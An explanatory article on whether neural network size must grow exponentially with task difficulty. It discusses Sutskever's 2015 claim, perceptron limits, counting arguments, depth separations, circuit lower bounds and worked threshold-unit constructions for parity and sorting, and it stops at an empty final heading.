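# Does the Size of a Neural Network Have to Grow Exponentially with the Difficulty of Its Task?

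## What does it mean for a network's size to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Programmers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure adjusts the many numbers in it until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Such networks recognise faces, transcribe speech and write text. One of the oldest questions about them is how large they must become as their tasks get harder. If size had to grow exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor with each added step of difficulty, no computer could hold a network for any but the simplest problems. If it has to grow only polynomially, no faster than a fixed power of the difficulty such as the square or the cube, large computers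 may be able to handle hard tasks.

Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, claimed in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* that for a very wide variety of problems, the number of units a network needs is "far from exponential". The essay appeared in January 2015 as a guest post on the blog of Yisong Yue, a machine-learning professor at Caltech. To test the claim, we need to know what a unit is and what the growth is measured against.

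### Units, weights and parameters

A unit is one artificial neuron, a loose imitation of a nerve cell. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The simplest kind is the threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set value, called the threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a unit has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, all weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 2, it outputs 1 exactly when at least two of its inputs are 1.

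A network's units are arranged in layers. The inputs feed the first layer, its outputs feed the next, and so on up to the output. The layers between the inputs and the output are called hidden layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer. In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds, which together are called the network's parameters.

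"Size" can mean the number of units or the number of parameters. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 units each have a million weights between them, and doubling both widths raises that to four million. In general, the number of parameters in a fully connected network of fixed depth grows roughly as the square of the number of units.

The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the number of units, but this doesn't affect whether growth is polynomial or exponential. A network with n² units has on the order of n⁴ parameters, which is still a fixed power of n. A network with 2ⁿ parameters has on the order of 2^(n/2) units, which doubles each time n increases by two. The square relationship can fail for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Their number of units grows with the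 size of the image, while their number of parameters may hardly change.

### The price of memorising every answer

Suppose the task is to answer yes or no to a black-and-white picture of n pixels. Each pixel is on or off, so there are 2ⁿ possible pictures. One design has a hidden unit for each possible picture. Take the three-pixel picture on, off, on. A unit with weights +1, −1 and +1 and a threshold of 2 outputs 1 for that picture, because the sum is 2, and 0 for the other seven, whose sums are all 1 or less. An output unit gives a weight of 1 to every hidden unit whose picture should get a yes, and 0 to the rest. This design can carry out any rule, even an arbitrary one. It needs eight hidden units for three pixels and sixteen for four, and the number doubles with each additional pixel.

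| Inputs (n) | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 900 | 27,000 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 784 | 614,656 | about 482 million | about 1.0 × 10²³⁶ |

The last row is for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which is enough for one handwritten digit. The observable universe holds about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the memorising network for a picture this size could not be built. In the top row, the cube and the exponential are nearly equal, so an experimenter who tried only ten inputs could not tell whether the growth was cubic or exponential.

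Sutskever also pictured one neuron for every conceivable case, and compared this with two standard machine learning methods. The nearest-neighbour method stores examples and copies the answer of the closest one. A support vector machine separates classes using selected examples, and on very hard problems it would have to keep almost all the examples. Both methods succeed with enough data, but the amount they need is generally exponential.

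Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT gave a similar account decades earlier in *Linear Separation and Learning* (1968). They compared learning machines with "complete storage", which copies every example into memory. Complete storage works for any set of data, but it needs room for the whole set and provides no reasonable guess about a case outside it. Nearest neighbour, which uses the answer from the closest stored example, fixes the second problem on many tasks. It fails badly on parity, the task of saying whether the number of ones among the inputs is odd. Flipping a single input always reverses the answer, so the closest stored example usually gives the wrong one, and the method can do worse than chance even when most of the possible inputs are in memory.

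### Three measures of difficulty

A network's size has a growth rate only across a family of tasks ordered by difficulty, because a single task at a single setting needs some fixed number of units. Researchers order tasks by the number of inputs, the accuracy required, or the number of steps a solution takes, and a result on one of these scales may not hold on another.

Circuit theory usually measures a task's difficulty by its number of inputs, n. This number is easy to count, and it limits how large a network has to be, because a memorising network can do any yes-or-no task on n bits with at most about 2ⁿ threshold units. But n can be a misleading guide to difficulty. A single unit can tell whether the top left pixel is on in a picture of ten pixels or ten million. Scanning a handwritten digit at 56 by 56 pixels instead of 28 by 28 raises n from 784 to 3,136 and multiplies the number of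 possible pictures by 2²³⁵², but people don't find the digit any harder to read.

Accuracy matters most when the output is a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. A crude network could approximate a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1, by cutting the range of every variable into steps of width ε and storing one value for each resulting cell. This takes (1/ε)ᵈ cells. With steps of 0.01, two variables need 10,000 cells and ten variables need 10²⁰. Mathematicians call this exponential growth in d the curse of dimensionality. If d stays at two and the required accuracy increases, the number of cells grows as the square of 1/ε, which is polynomial. But each further decimal place of accuracy multiplies the number of cells by 100, so the same growth is exponential in the number of decimal places.

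The number of steps is the natural measure of difficulty for anything a person would work out on paper. By the school method, adding two n-digit numbers takes about n steps, and multiplying them takes about n² single-digit products. Human working time is a rough substitute for the number of steps, and it allows comparison between tasks that have no common n, such as recognising a friend and checking a tax return. But it also reflects what people happen to be good at. Most people need minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, which a very small circuit can do, and a fraction of a second to recognise a face, which computers could not do well for decades.

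Reducing the number of steps can also increase the size a machine needs. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) considers two ways a machine might decide whether a figure is all in one piece. It could trace paths through the figure step by step, or it could examine every possible dividing curve at once, which Minsky and Papert expected to take an enormous amount of machinery. They wanted to know how much extra machinery it takes to save a given number of steps. A network's steps are its layers, so limiting its depth may require more width.

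### From perceptrons to deep networks

The worry about scale goes back to the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert analysed a form in which fixed tests on a picture feed a single threshold unit, and training adjusts only the weights on the tests. They pointed out that its ability to learn was well understood, because the training rule finds suitable weights if any exist. But they had come across no work on which tasks have suitable weights.

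Some tasks need relatively few tests. A figure is convex if the midpoint between any two of its points also lies inside it, so a perceptron can check convexity with one test for each pair of points. An image of 784 pixels needs at most about 307,000 tests. Minsky and Papert warned that the number of tests still rises as a power of the number of pixels, and they did not regard such results as practical successes.

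Parity was far worse. Minsky and Papert considered tests called masks, each of which outputs 1 when every pixel in some chosen set is on. For three pixels a, b and c, the expression a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc equals 1 when an odd number of pixels are on and 0 otherwise, and each product in it is a mask. They proved that a perceptron that uses only masks needs all 2ⁿ of them to compute the parity of n pixels, and that the weights also have to grow as powers of two. By their count, the weights take about n × 2ⁿ bits to store, twice as many as memorising the answers as a list of every pattern with an even number of pixels on.

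Parity itself does not need exponentially many units, because a formula in the same paper yields a small network for it. For a picture of n pixels, the network has n threshold units, and unit number k outputs 1 when at least k pixels are on. The network adds up these outputs with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. For three pixels, two of them on, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which is correct because two is even. So 784 units of this kind can do what would take 2⁷⁸⁴ masks. However, every one of these units takes input from the entire picture, whereas Minsky and Papert wanted to know how much a machine can achieve by combining tests of a few pixels each.

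Many readers nevertheless took *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book that grew out of this work, as proof that neural networks had no future. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, replied that it had shown only that machines with one layer have serious limits. He and Minsky had asked which tasks require many training repetitions or a lot of hardware for a given machine. A small one-layer perceptron easily tells triangles from squares, he wrote, but it takes a very large network to learn whether a figure is one connected object.

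By the time of Sutskever's essay, networks of ten to twenty layers were practical to train, and he gave four arguments for their power. First, deep networks learn computations, while conventional statistical models learn simple patterns or clusters. Second, a circuit with one layer for each time step can carry out any algorithm, so deeper networks can run longer algorithms. Third, threshold units do more per layer than ordinary logic gates, so a network with two hidden layers and a modest number of units can sort N numbers of N bits each. Fourth, people recognise objects in about a tenth of a second, although their neurons are slow and their brains are not exponentially large, which suggests that a network of about ten layers could do the same.

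Sutskever thought these arguments were strong but did not present them as a proof, and he admitted that nobody can predict whether a deep network will solve a given problem. His reasoning also switches its measure of difficulty from the number of inputs to human time. The size he rules out, one neuron per conceivable case, is exponential in the number of inputs. The bound he proposes instead covers whatever a person can do in a fraction of a second.

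### Existence, trainability and affordability

His conclusion is that some setting of the weights in a network of moderate size solves the problem. It does not establish whether anyone can find that setting. In an interview with David Beyer, published as *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (2015), Sutskever called the existence of such a setting "the primary question", arguing that no learning algorithm can succeed with a model that has no good setting. Once we know that one exists, he said, what remains is to get the data and train.

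That last part can be harder than it sounds. *Success is the only possible outcome*, course slides by Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) that draw on Sutskever's own, gives Python programs as an example of something powerful but not learnable, because a short program may solve a task, yet no learning algorithm can reliably produce it from examples of inputs and outputs. Logistic regression, in effect a single unit that outputs a probability, is learnable but weak. Parity shows that neural networks can also be powerful enough for a task but hard to train on it. With two inputs, parity is just whether they differ, and Papert cited an experiment in which a simulated network took 2,232 training repetitions to learn even that. For larger versions, Tesauro and Janssens (1988) pointed to analyses of related learning methods which suggested that training time rises exponentially with the order of the task,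 the number of inputs that at least one test must take in together. For parity, the order is n. So although a network of 784 units for parity certainly exists, training may never find it.

Whether a network is small enough to be practical is a third question, and knowing that its size is polynomial does not settle it. A size of 1.01ⁿ is exponential, but at n = 784 it is only about 2,400 units, while n¹⁰, a polynomial, is roughly 9 × 10²⁸. Larger networks also need more data. By Sutskever's rough calculation, a network with N parameters of 32 bits each is safe from overfitting, that is, from fitting its training examples much better than new ones, once it has more than about 32N examples. (He thought that 4N might be enough if most of the bits are noise.) A fully connected network with n³ units for the 28 by 28 picture could have on the order of 10¹⁷ weights. At four bytes each, these would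 fill several hundred million gigabytes, and at 32 examples per parameter, training would require more than 10¹⁸ labelled pictures.

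## Which tasks need exponentially many units?

The memorising network may use far more than the necessary number of units with its 2ⁿ. For yes-or-no tasks, a better design can halve the exponent to n/2, but a counting argument shows that for almost every such task no design can do better.

### Counting tasks and counting networks

A yes-or-no task on n bits can be written as a table with 2ⁿ rows, one for each possible input, with a yes or no in each row. Mathematicians call such a table a Boolean function. Two bits give four rows and so 2⁴ = 16 possible tables, three bits give 256, and n bits give 2^(2ⁿ). In most of these tables, the answers look as random as coin tosses.

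Next we need to know how many different functions one threshold unit can compute. Kane and Williams (2015), in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, give a short proof of a bound on this number that Roychowdhury, Siu and Orlitsky found in the 1990s. For a unit with m incoming connections, the proof counts how many of the network's 2ⁿ possible inputs make the unit output 1, and, for each connection, how many of those inputs also make it carry a 1. These m + 1 counts uniquely identify the unit's function.

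To see why, suppose two units with the same connections and the same tallies computed different functions. Some inputs would get a 1 only from unit A, and equally many would get a 1 only from unit B. Each connection would carry a 1 equally often in the two groups, so unit A's weighted sums would have the same total over both. But unit A's sums all reach its threshold in the first group and all fall short of it in the second, so the totals can't be equal. The connections and tallies therefore determine the function. Each tally is a whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ, so a unit with m connections can compute at most (2ⁿ + 1)^(m+1) functions.

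In a network of s units, numbered so that each takes input only from the n original bits and lower-numbered units, unit k has at most n + k − 1 connections. Multiplying the bounds for all s units shows that networks of this size can together compute at most about 2^(n(ns + s²/2)) functions. To cover all 2^(2ⁿ) functions, the exponent must reach 2ⁿ. Once s is much larger than n, the s² term dominates, so s must be at least about √(2ⁿ/n). With that many units, the exponent is still only about half of 2ⁿ, so these networks compute only a vanishing fraction of the functions.

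For n = 100, the bound is about 10¹⁴ units, and for the 28 by 28 picture, where n = 784, it is about 4 × 10¹¹⁶. It holds for any choice of depth and weights, and it is nearly exact. Šíma (2008), in *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models*, credits Lupanov with a four-layer design from 1961 that computes any function of n bits with on the order of √(2ⁿ/n) threshold units. The saving over the memorising network is smaller than the unit counts suggest, because most functions also need on the order of 2ⁿ/n connections, which is about 10²⁸ weights at n = 100.

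Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) make the same point in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, using bits of description instead of units. Picking out one function among 2^(2ⁿ) takes at least 2ⁿ bits. Since networks of feasible size are useful in practice, they infer that the functions people care about must belong to a much smaller class. We can't determine which functions are in that class by counting, because the count doesn't depend on the properties of any particular function.

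### Storing the answers in the weights

Many modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU's output can be any non-negative number, so a single connection can carry many bits at once. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) uses this to compute any function of n bits with on the order of 2^(n/2) ReLUs, each with a few connections.

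The construction is easiest to follow with four input bits, which give a table of 16 answers. It splits the table into four pieces of four answers, one for each setting of the first two bits, and stores each piece as a single weight. For example, the answers yes, no, yes, yes become the binary number 1011, so the weight is eleven. The first part of the network selects the stored number that matches the first two bits. The second part recovers that number's binary digits by testing whether it is at least 8, subtracting 8 if so, testing the remainder against 4, and so on. It then outputs the digit at the position given by the last two bits. Each test takes a fixed number of units, and for n input bits each part of the network needs about 2^(n/2) tests.

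Claude Shannon showed that almost all functions need circuits of about 2ⁿ/n ordinary two-input logic gates, a result that *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) recounts. The ReLU network uses exponentially fewer units because it stores the entire table of 2ⁿ answers in its enormous weights. For n = 100, it stores 2⁵⁰ numbers, each with 2⁵⁰ binary digits. For this reason, He and Papakonstantinou propose measuring a network's size by the number of bits needed to write down all its weights. They prove that some functions need more than 2ⁿ⁻¹/n bits, which is half of Shannon's figure.

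Perfect precision would not remove the exponential requirement either. In *On the Computation of Boolean Functions by Analog Circuits of Bounded Fan-In*, Turán and Vatan (1997) studied circuits that add, subtract, halve and take absolute values. A ReLU is easy to build from these operations. Almost all functions need on the order of 2^(n/2) of them, even if the circuit may use constants with infinitely many digits. If the circuit must average two numbers instead of adding them, the requirement rises again to about 2ⁿ/n, because averaging cannot magnify small differences, and a circuit needs to magnify them to read a long number digit by digit.

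Weights in working networks usually have 32 bits or fewer. A 32-bit weight can hold at most 32 answers from the table, so in practice the trick saves only a constant factor.

### Smooth functions of many variables

A random table is as irregular as a function can be. In many real tasks, the inputs are numbers, and a small change in the input should make only a small change in the output. Such functions need few units when they have few variables, but with many variables the counting argument applies again.

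Some functions of d variables can't be approximated to within an error of 0.05 unless the network's weights hold at least 10ᵈ bits, even if each variable lies between 0 and 1 and the output never changes faster than the input. Dividing the range of each variable into ten equal steps makes 10ᵈ cells. Within each cell, the function can rise from 0 at the edge to a peak of 0.05 in the middle, or sink to a dip of −0.05, without becoming too steep. The choice between peak and dip is free in every cell. A network with an error below 0.05 must output a positive number at each peak and a negative number at each dip, so its weights have to encode all 10ᵈ choices.

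Ten variables require 10 billion bits. For an error of ε instead of 0.05, the same argument gives (1/(2ε))ᵈ bits, which grows as ε⁻ᵈ. Halving the error for a function of ten variables multiplies the requirement by 1,024. The grid of stored values grows at the same rate, so no method can do much better for this class of functions. The curse of dimensionality comes from the variety of functions in the class, so a better architecture cannot remove it.

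Smoothness lowers the exponent. If the function's first m derivatives must also stay within fixed limits, a bump of width w can be only about wᵐ high, and the required size falls to roughly ε^(−d/m). For a function of 784 variables, however, m would have to be in the hundreds for the network to be small enough to be practical.

The bump argument concerns the largest error anywhere. A small average error is a weaker requirement, but Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* that some functions with a slope of at most 1 are still out of reach. For such a function, no network is accurate enough on average if its size and the number of bits in its weights are both polynomial in d. The proof is again by counting, and nobody knows whether an algorithm could compute the function even in exponential time.

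These results assume that the function can vary freely in all d directions. But photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and many useful functions are combinations of functions that take only a few inputs each.

### Networks with too few layers

A function that a deep network can compute with few units may need exponentially many in a shallow one. A simple example is multiplying n numbers together.

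Lin and colleagues showed that four units are enough to multiply two numbers, u and v. Their design uses the identity uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4. For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Over a short stretch of its curve, a unit with a smooth, curved response outputs approximately a constant, plus a multiple of its input, plus a multiple of the input's square. If one unit receives u + v and another receives −u − v, adding their outputs cancels the multiples of the input and leaves a constant plus a multiple of (u + v)². Two more units do the same for u − v, and subtracting their total from the first removes the constant and leaves a multiple of uv. Scaling the inputs down and the output up makes the result as accurate as we like.

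A deep network can multiply n numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and continue until one number is left. This takes n − 1 multiplications and therefore fewer than 4n units. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer needs exactly 2ⁿ units if it is to approximate the product as closely as we like. They also described designs for the depths in between, which multiply the numbers in larger groups. For 64 numbers, their formula gives these sizes:

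| Hidden layers | Numbers multiplied at a time | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2 | 8 | 2,304 |
| 3 | 4 | 336 |
| 6 | 2 | 252 |

Adding one hidden layer gives almost all of the reduction in the number of units. Only the figure for one hidden layer has been proven to be the minimum, though Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that their general formula for other depths is close to the best possible.

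Whether the number of units must grow exponentially also depends on the type of unit and the type of input. The proof does not cover ReLUs, because their output consists of straight pieces, and following a curve more closely takes more pieces. If the n inputs are bits, their product is 1 only when all of them are 1, so a single threshold unit with a threshold of n can compute it.

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a function of d variables that a network with one hidden layer can't approximate with an average squared error below some fixed amount unless its width is exponential in d. The result holds for nearly every type of unit, including ReLUs, and for weights of any size. The function's value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, so it oscillates equally in every direction. Each unit in the first hidden layer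 responds to changes along only one direction, and in a space of many dimensions it takes exponentially many directions to come close to all of them. A network with two hidden layers needs only polynomial width, growing as d^(19/4), because it can use the first layer to compute the sum of the squared coordinates and the second to compute the required function of that sum.

Eldan and Shamir's theorem compares growth rates and does not describe a practical network. At d = 784, d^(19/4) is about 6 × 10¹³, and the theorem's constants are unknown.

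The gap in size between shallow and deep networks can be larger when the deep network has more layers. Eldan and Shamir summarise Telgarsky's construction of a network that turns a single input number into a zigzag. The number of teeth doubles with each layer, so twenty narrow layers produce about a million. The output of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs changes slope at most once per unit, so such a network would need about as many units as the zigzag has corners.

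A network with enough layers can compute all of these functions without exponentially many units. They therefore aren't evidence against Sutskever's claim, which was about networks of ten layers or more.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Some problems, such as satisfiability, probably need very large networks at any depth. The input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true. Checking one setting is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ settings, and no known method is guaranteed to avoid an exponential search.

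P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability and many scheduling and route-planning problems are NP-hard. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem.

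A proof by He and Papakonstantinou shows that when a polynomial-time program writes out a ReLU network for each input length, the problems such networks can solve are exactly those in P. So if P and NP are different, no such program can produce networks that solve satisfiability.

But a small network might exist even if no fast program can write it out. An extremely long search could find weights that work for all formulas of a given length. To rule this out, we need the stronger assumption that some problem in NP has no family of polynomial-size circuits, written NP ⊄ P/poly. The best-known reason to believe this comes from Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, who proved in 1980 that if satisfiability had small circuits, an infinite series of problem classes would collapse to its second level. Theorists believe that each class in the series is harder than the one before.

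Even under this assumption, the necessary size might not be exponential. For example, a size of n^(log₂ n) grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. At n = 784 it is about 7 × 10²⁷, which is still far too large to build. The assumption also concerns networks that answer every case correctly, so a network that handles most of the delivery routes a company plans could be much smaller.

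### How little anyone has proved about particular functions

Theorists are far from proving that NP-hard problems need large networks. They cannot even rule out that polynomial-size networks could solve every problem in EXP, a much larger class made up of the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

The counting argument can single out a hard function indirectly. If all functions of n bits are listed in order, one of them is the first that no network of √(2ⁿ/n) units computes. But computing any of its values this way would mean searching an immense list of networks. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in the 1970s that deciding which sentences are true in a certain formal language takes exponentially many gates, but that problem is far harder than anything in NP. No one has yet found a function that an algorithm can compute in a reasonable time and proved that small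 networks cannot compute it.

*A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* reports that, for circuits of ordinary logic gates, the best known lower bound for a specific function of n inputs is slightly above 3n gates. For n = 784, that is around 2,400 gates, while almost all functions need about 10²³³. The technique behind the bound cannot prove one as high as 5n.

One strong result for networks of threshold units concerns the task of deciding whether the number of positions where two lists of n bits both have a 1 is odd. Hajnal and colleagues proved in 1993 that a network with one hidden layer cannot do this with polynomially many units if its weights are also of polynomial size, while a small network with two hidden layers can. The proof depends on the limit on the weights, and Vardi and colleagues describe removing that limit as a longstanding open problem. *Kronecker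 Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar open problem for networks whose hidden units each test whether a weighted sum exactly equals a target, and whose output only adds up the results. Proving that some specific function needs more than polynomially many of these units has been a major open problem for decades.

Until 2015, nobody had proved that any specific function needs more than a linear number of threshold units in a network with one hidden layer and unrestricted weights. Kane and Williams then proved that a particular function of n input bits needs at least about n^1.5 units. Half of the bits form a table, and the other half form about log₂ n groups. The parities of these groups give the address of the table entry that the function outputs.

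The proof starts with a network that computes this function. It fills the table with the answers of a hard function of about log₂ n bits, which must exist by the counting argument. It then sets nearly all the other inputs at random, leaving one free in each group. Each free bit can still flip the parity of its group, so the free bits can still select any entry in the table. But most of the hidden units have become constant, because the fixed bits push their sums so far above or below the threshold that the free bits can't change their outputs. Only about one unit in √n still depends on the free bits. These remaining units have to compute the hard function, which takes nearly n units in a network with one hidden layer, so the original network must have had about n × √n units.

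Kane and Williams obtained the same bound with a modified function for two hidden layers of threshold units whose outputs feed a majority vote. In both cases the full bound is n^1.5 / (log n)³, up to an unknown constant factor. For 784 inputs, n^1.5 is 21,952, and dividing by (log₂ n)³ gives about 25, ignoring the constant.

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) extends this result to networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, whose output climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. It assumes polynomial weights and clearly different outputs for yes and no. The proof approximates sigmoid units with low-degree polynomials because the units do not become constant when most of their inputs are fixed. The best earlier bound for sigmoid networks of fixed depth with unrestricted weights was n^(1/4), which is about five units for 784 inputs. The 2026 paper raises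 this to about n/log n for networks with one hidden layer.

Eldan and Shamir found an exponential gap for real-valued functions, but Vardi and colleagues showed why it is hard to go further. They called a function benign if its slope is at most polynomial in d and an algorithm can compute it in exponential time or less. Telgarsky's zigzag is too steep to be benign. Proving that polynomial-size networks of four layers cannot approximate some benign function would settle another longstanding open problem, by showing that polynomial-size threshold circuits of two layers cannot solve every problem in EXP. With no limit on depth, even much smaller lower bounds are hard to prove. A proof that some benign function computable in polynomial time needs more than about d log² d units would settle whether threshold circuits of linear size can solve everything in P.

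For networks with six or more layers, a proof would also have to avoid an obstacle that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in 1997. Most known proofs that small circuits cannot compute a certain function rely on a property that nearly all functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that a computer can check quickly from a function's table of answers. Such a check would also distinguish random tables from those of pseudorandom functions, which small circuits can compute but which look random to any fast test. Cryptographers widely believe that pseudorandom functions exist. If they are right, proofs of this type cannot work against any class of networks powerful enough to compute pseudorandom functions.

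Nobody has proved that tasks like recognising a friend's face need exponentially many units, or that a small network can do them, because these tasks haven't been defined precisely enough for a proof.

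## Why is a polynomial number of units enough for any task with an efficient algorithm?

Almost all functions need exponentially many units, but functions that computers can calculate quickly do not. If a simple computer can finish a task in T steps, a network of about T log T threshold units can do it too. So any task with a polynomial-time algorithm can be done by a network of polynomial size.

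### Unrolling an algorithm

Theorists usually count an algorithm's steps on a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that visits one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines the symbol to write, the machine's next state and the direction the head moves, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. An ordinary program needs more steps on a Turing machine than on a laptop, but only by a polynomial factor, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time on one also does on the other.

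We can turn a run of T steps into a circuit using a grid with a row for each time step and a column for each cell the machine's head could reach. The head moves one cell per step, so the number of columns is at most proportional to T. Each entry records the cell's symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. An entry depends only on three entries in the row above: the same cell and its two neighbours. Copies of one small circuit can therefore compute each row from the one before, and the last row contains the answer. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, state that a network of threshold units with depth of order T and size of order T² can carry out any computation of T steps.

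Most of that network only copies symbols, because each step changes only the cell under the head. A more careful construction rewrites the program so that the head follows the same path for every input. The rewritten program takes about log T times as many steps, but the circuit then needs new gates only along the path. This gives on the order of T log T gates, a figure that Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, take from a textbook by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak. For a million steps, T² is a trillion, while T log₂ T is about 20 million.

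The gates in this circuit are AND, OR and NOT, and a single threshold unit can replace each of them:

| Gate | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| OR | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| NOT | −1 | 0 |

The NOT unit outputs 1 for an input of 0, because the sum of 0 reaches the threshold, and outputs 0 for an input of 1, because the sum is −1. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author, gives NOT a threshold of 1, but the sum can never reach 1, so that unit would always output 0. A network of ReLUs needs at most twice as many units as a network of threshold units. Livni and colleagues point out that subtracting one ReLU from another with a slightly different threshold gives the same output as a threshold unit, as long as the weighted sums are whole numbers.

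The theorem provides a separate network for each input length, whereas a single algorithm handles inputs of every length. The network may have about as many layers as the algorithm has steps. A ten-layer network performs only ten parallel steps, so this theorem alone does not support Sutskever's claim about networks of ten to twenty layers. Some long algorithms fit into a few layers because many of their steps can run at the same time. Most theorists believe that others would need more than polynomially many units to fit, but nobody has proved it.

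### Parity and sorting

A simple algorithm computes parity by going through the bits one at a time and tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd. At each step, the new answer is 1 if the old answer and the next bit differ. Two threshold units can compute this. The first outputs 1 when both are 1. The second adds the old answer and the next bit, subtracts twice the first unit's output, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 1. A list of 100 bits takes 99 such steps, so it needs 198 units. Combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes the same number of units but reduces the depth from 198 layers to 14, provided units can take input from any earlier layer.

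The counting network from Minsky and Papert's formula needs only one hidden layer. For 100 bits, it uses 100 counting units and an output unit with a threshold of 1. A memorising network would need a unit for each of the 2⁹⁹ patterns with an odd number of ones.

Sigmoid units can do it with far fewer connections. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* describes a network with two hidden layers, the first of which is a single unit. That unit takes the average of all n bits, and its output rises smoothly with the number of ones. For 100 bits, the outputs for two successive counts differ by at least 1/600. Each of the 100 units in the next layer takes input only from this unit. The kth unit magnifies these differences with a weight of about 8,300, so that its output is within a thousandth of 1 if the input has at least k ones and within a thousandth of 0 otherwise.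 The output unit combines these results with alternating weights, as in the counting network. The network has n connections into the first unit, n between the hidden layers and n into the output.

| Network for the parity of 100 bits | Layers, including the output | Units | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per odd pattern | 2 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | about 6 × 10³¹ |
| Counting units | 2 | 101 | 10,100 |
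| Combining bits in pairs | 14 | 198 | 495 |
| Sigmoid units | 3 | 102 | 300 |

With threshold units and any fixed number of layers, parity on n bits requires a number of connections that grows faster than n. The pairwise network avoids this only because its depth increases with n. Unlike a threshold unit, which can pass on only a single bit, a sigmoid unit can pass on the whole count as one number. The second hidden layer is also essential, because sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and weights of polynomial size need at least on the order of n²/log² n connections.

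Sorting is a more useful task, and two hidden layers are enough for it. This surprised Sutskever so much that he trained a small network to sort ten six-bit numbers, which he found easy. The ten numbers have 60 bits in total, so there are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, but 765 threshold units are enough to build a network that sorts every one correctly.

The first hidden layer compares the numbers. Ten numbers form 45 pairs, and one unit is enough to compare each pair. The bits of the second number have weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the bits of the first number have the same weights with a minus sign, and the threshold is 0. The unit outputs 1 exactly when the first number is no larger than the second. Another 60 units in this layer copy the input bits.

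A number's position in the sorted list is one plus the count of numbers that come before it, with ties going to whichever was first in the original list. This position is a weighted sum of nine comparison outputs plus a constant, so units in the second hidden layer can use it directly. That layer has 600 such units, one for each combination of the ten numbers, the positions p from 1 to 10 and the six binary digits. Each unit outputs 1 if its number's position is at least p and its digit is 1. It tests both conditions at once by adding ten times the digit to the position and checking whether the total is at least 10 + p. If the digit is 0, the total is at most 10, so the unit outputs 0.

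Finally, 60 output units produce the sorted list, one for each digit of each position. Each unit for position p adds the ten outputs for "at least p" and subtracts the ten for "at least p + 1". This leaves only the digit of the number whose position is exactly p.

This confirms Sutskever's count of two hidden layers. For N numbers of N bits, the same design takes about N³ units, or roughly a million for a hundred 100-bit numbers. The largest weight is then 2⁹⁹, which takes only 100 bits to write down. But adding such weights in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would lose the lowest digits of the numbers, so a practical network would have to split each comparison among several units.

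Sutskever also noted that a circuit of ordinary logic gates with so few layers would have to be gigantic. This is because sorting a list of bits reveals how many of them are 1. A threshold unit can test whether that count reaches a given number in one step, but circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need far more than polynomially many gates to do so.

### Functions built from small parts

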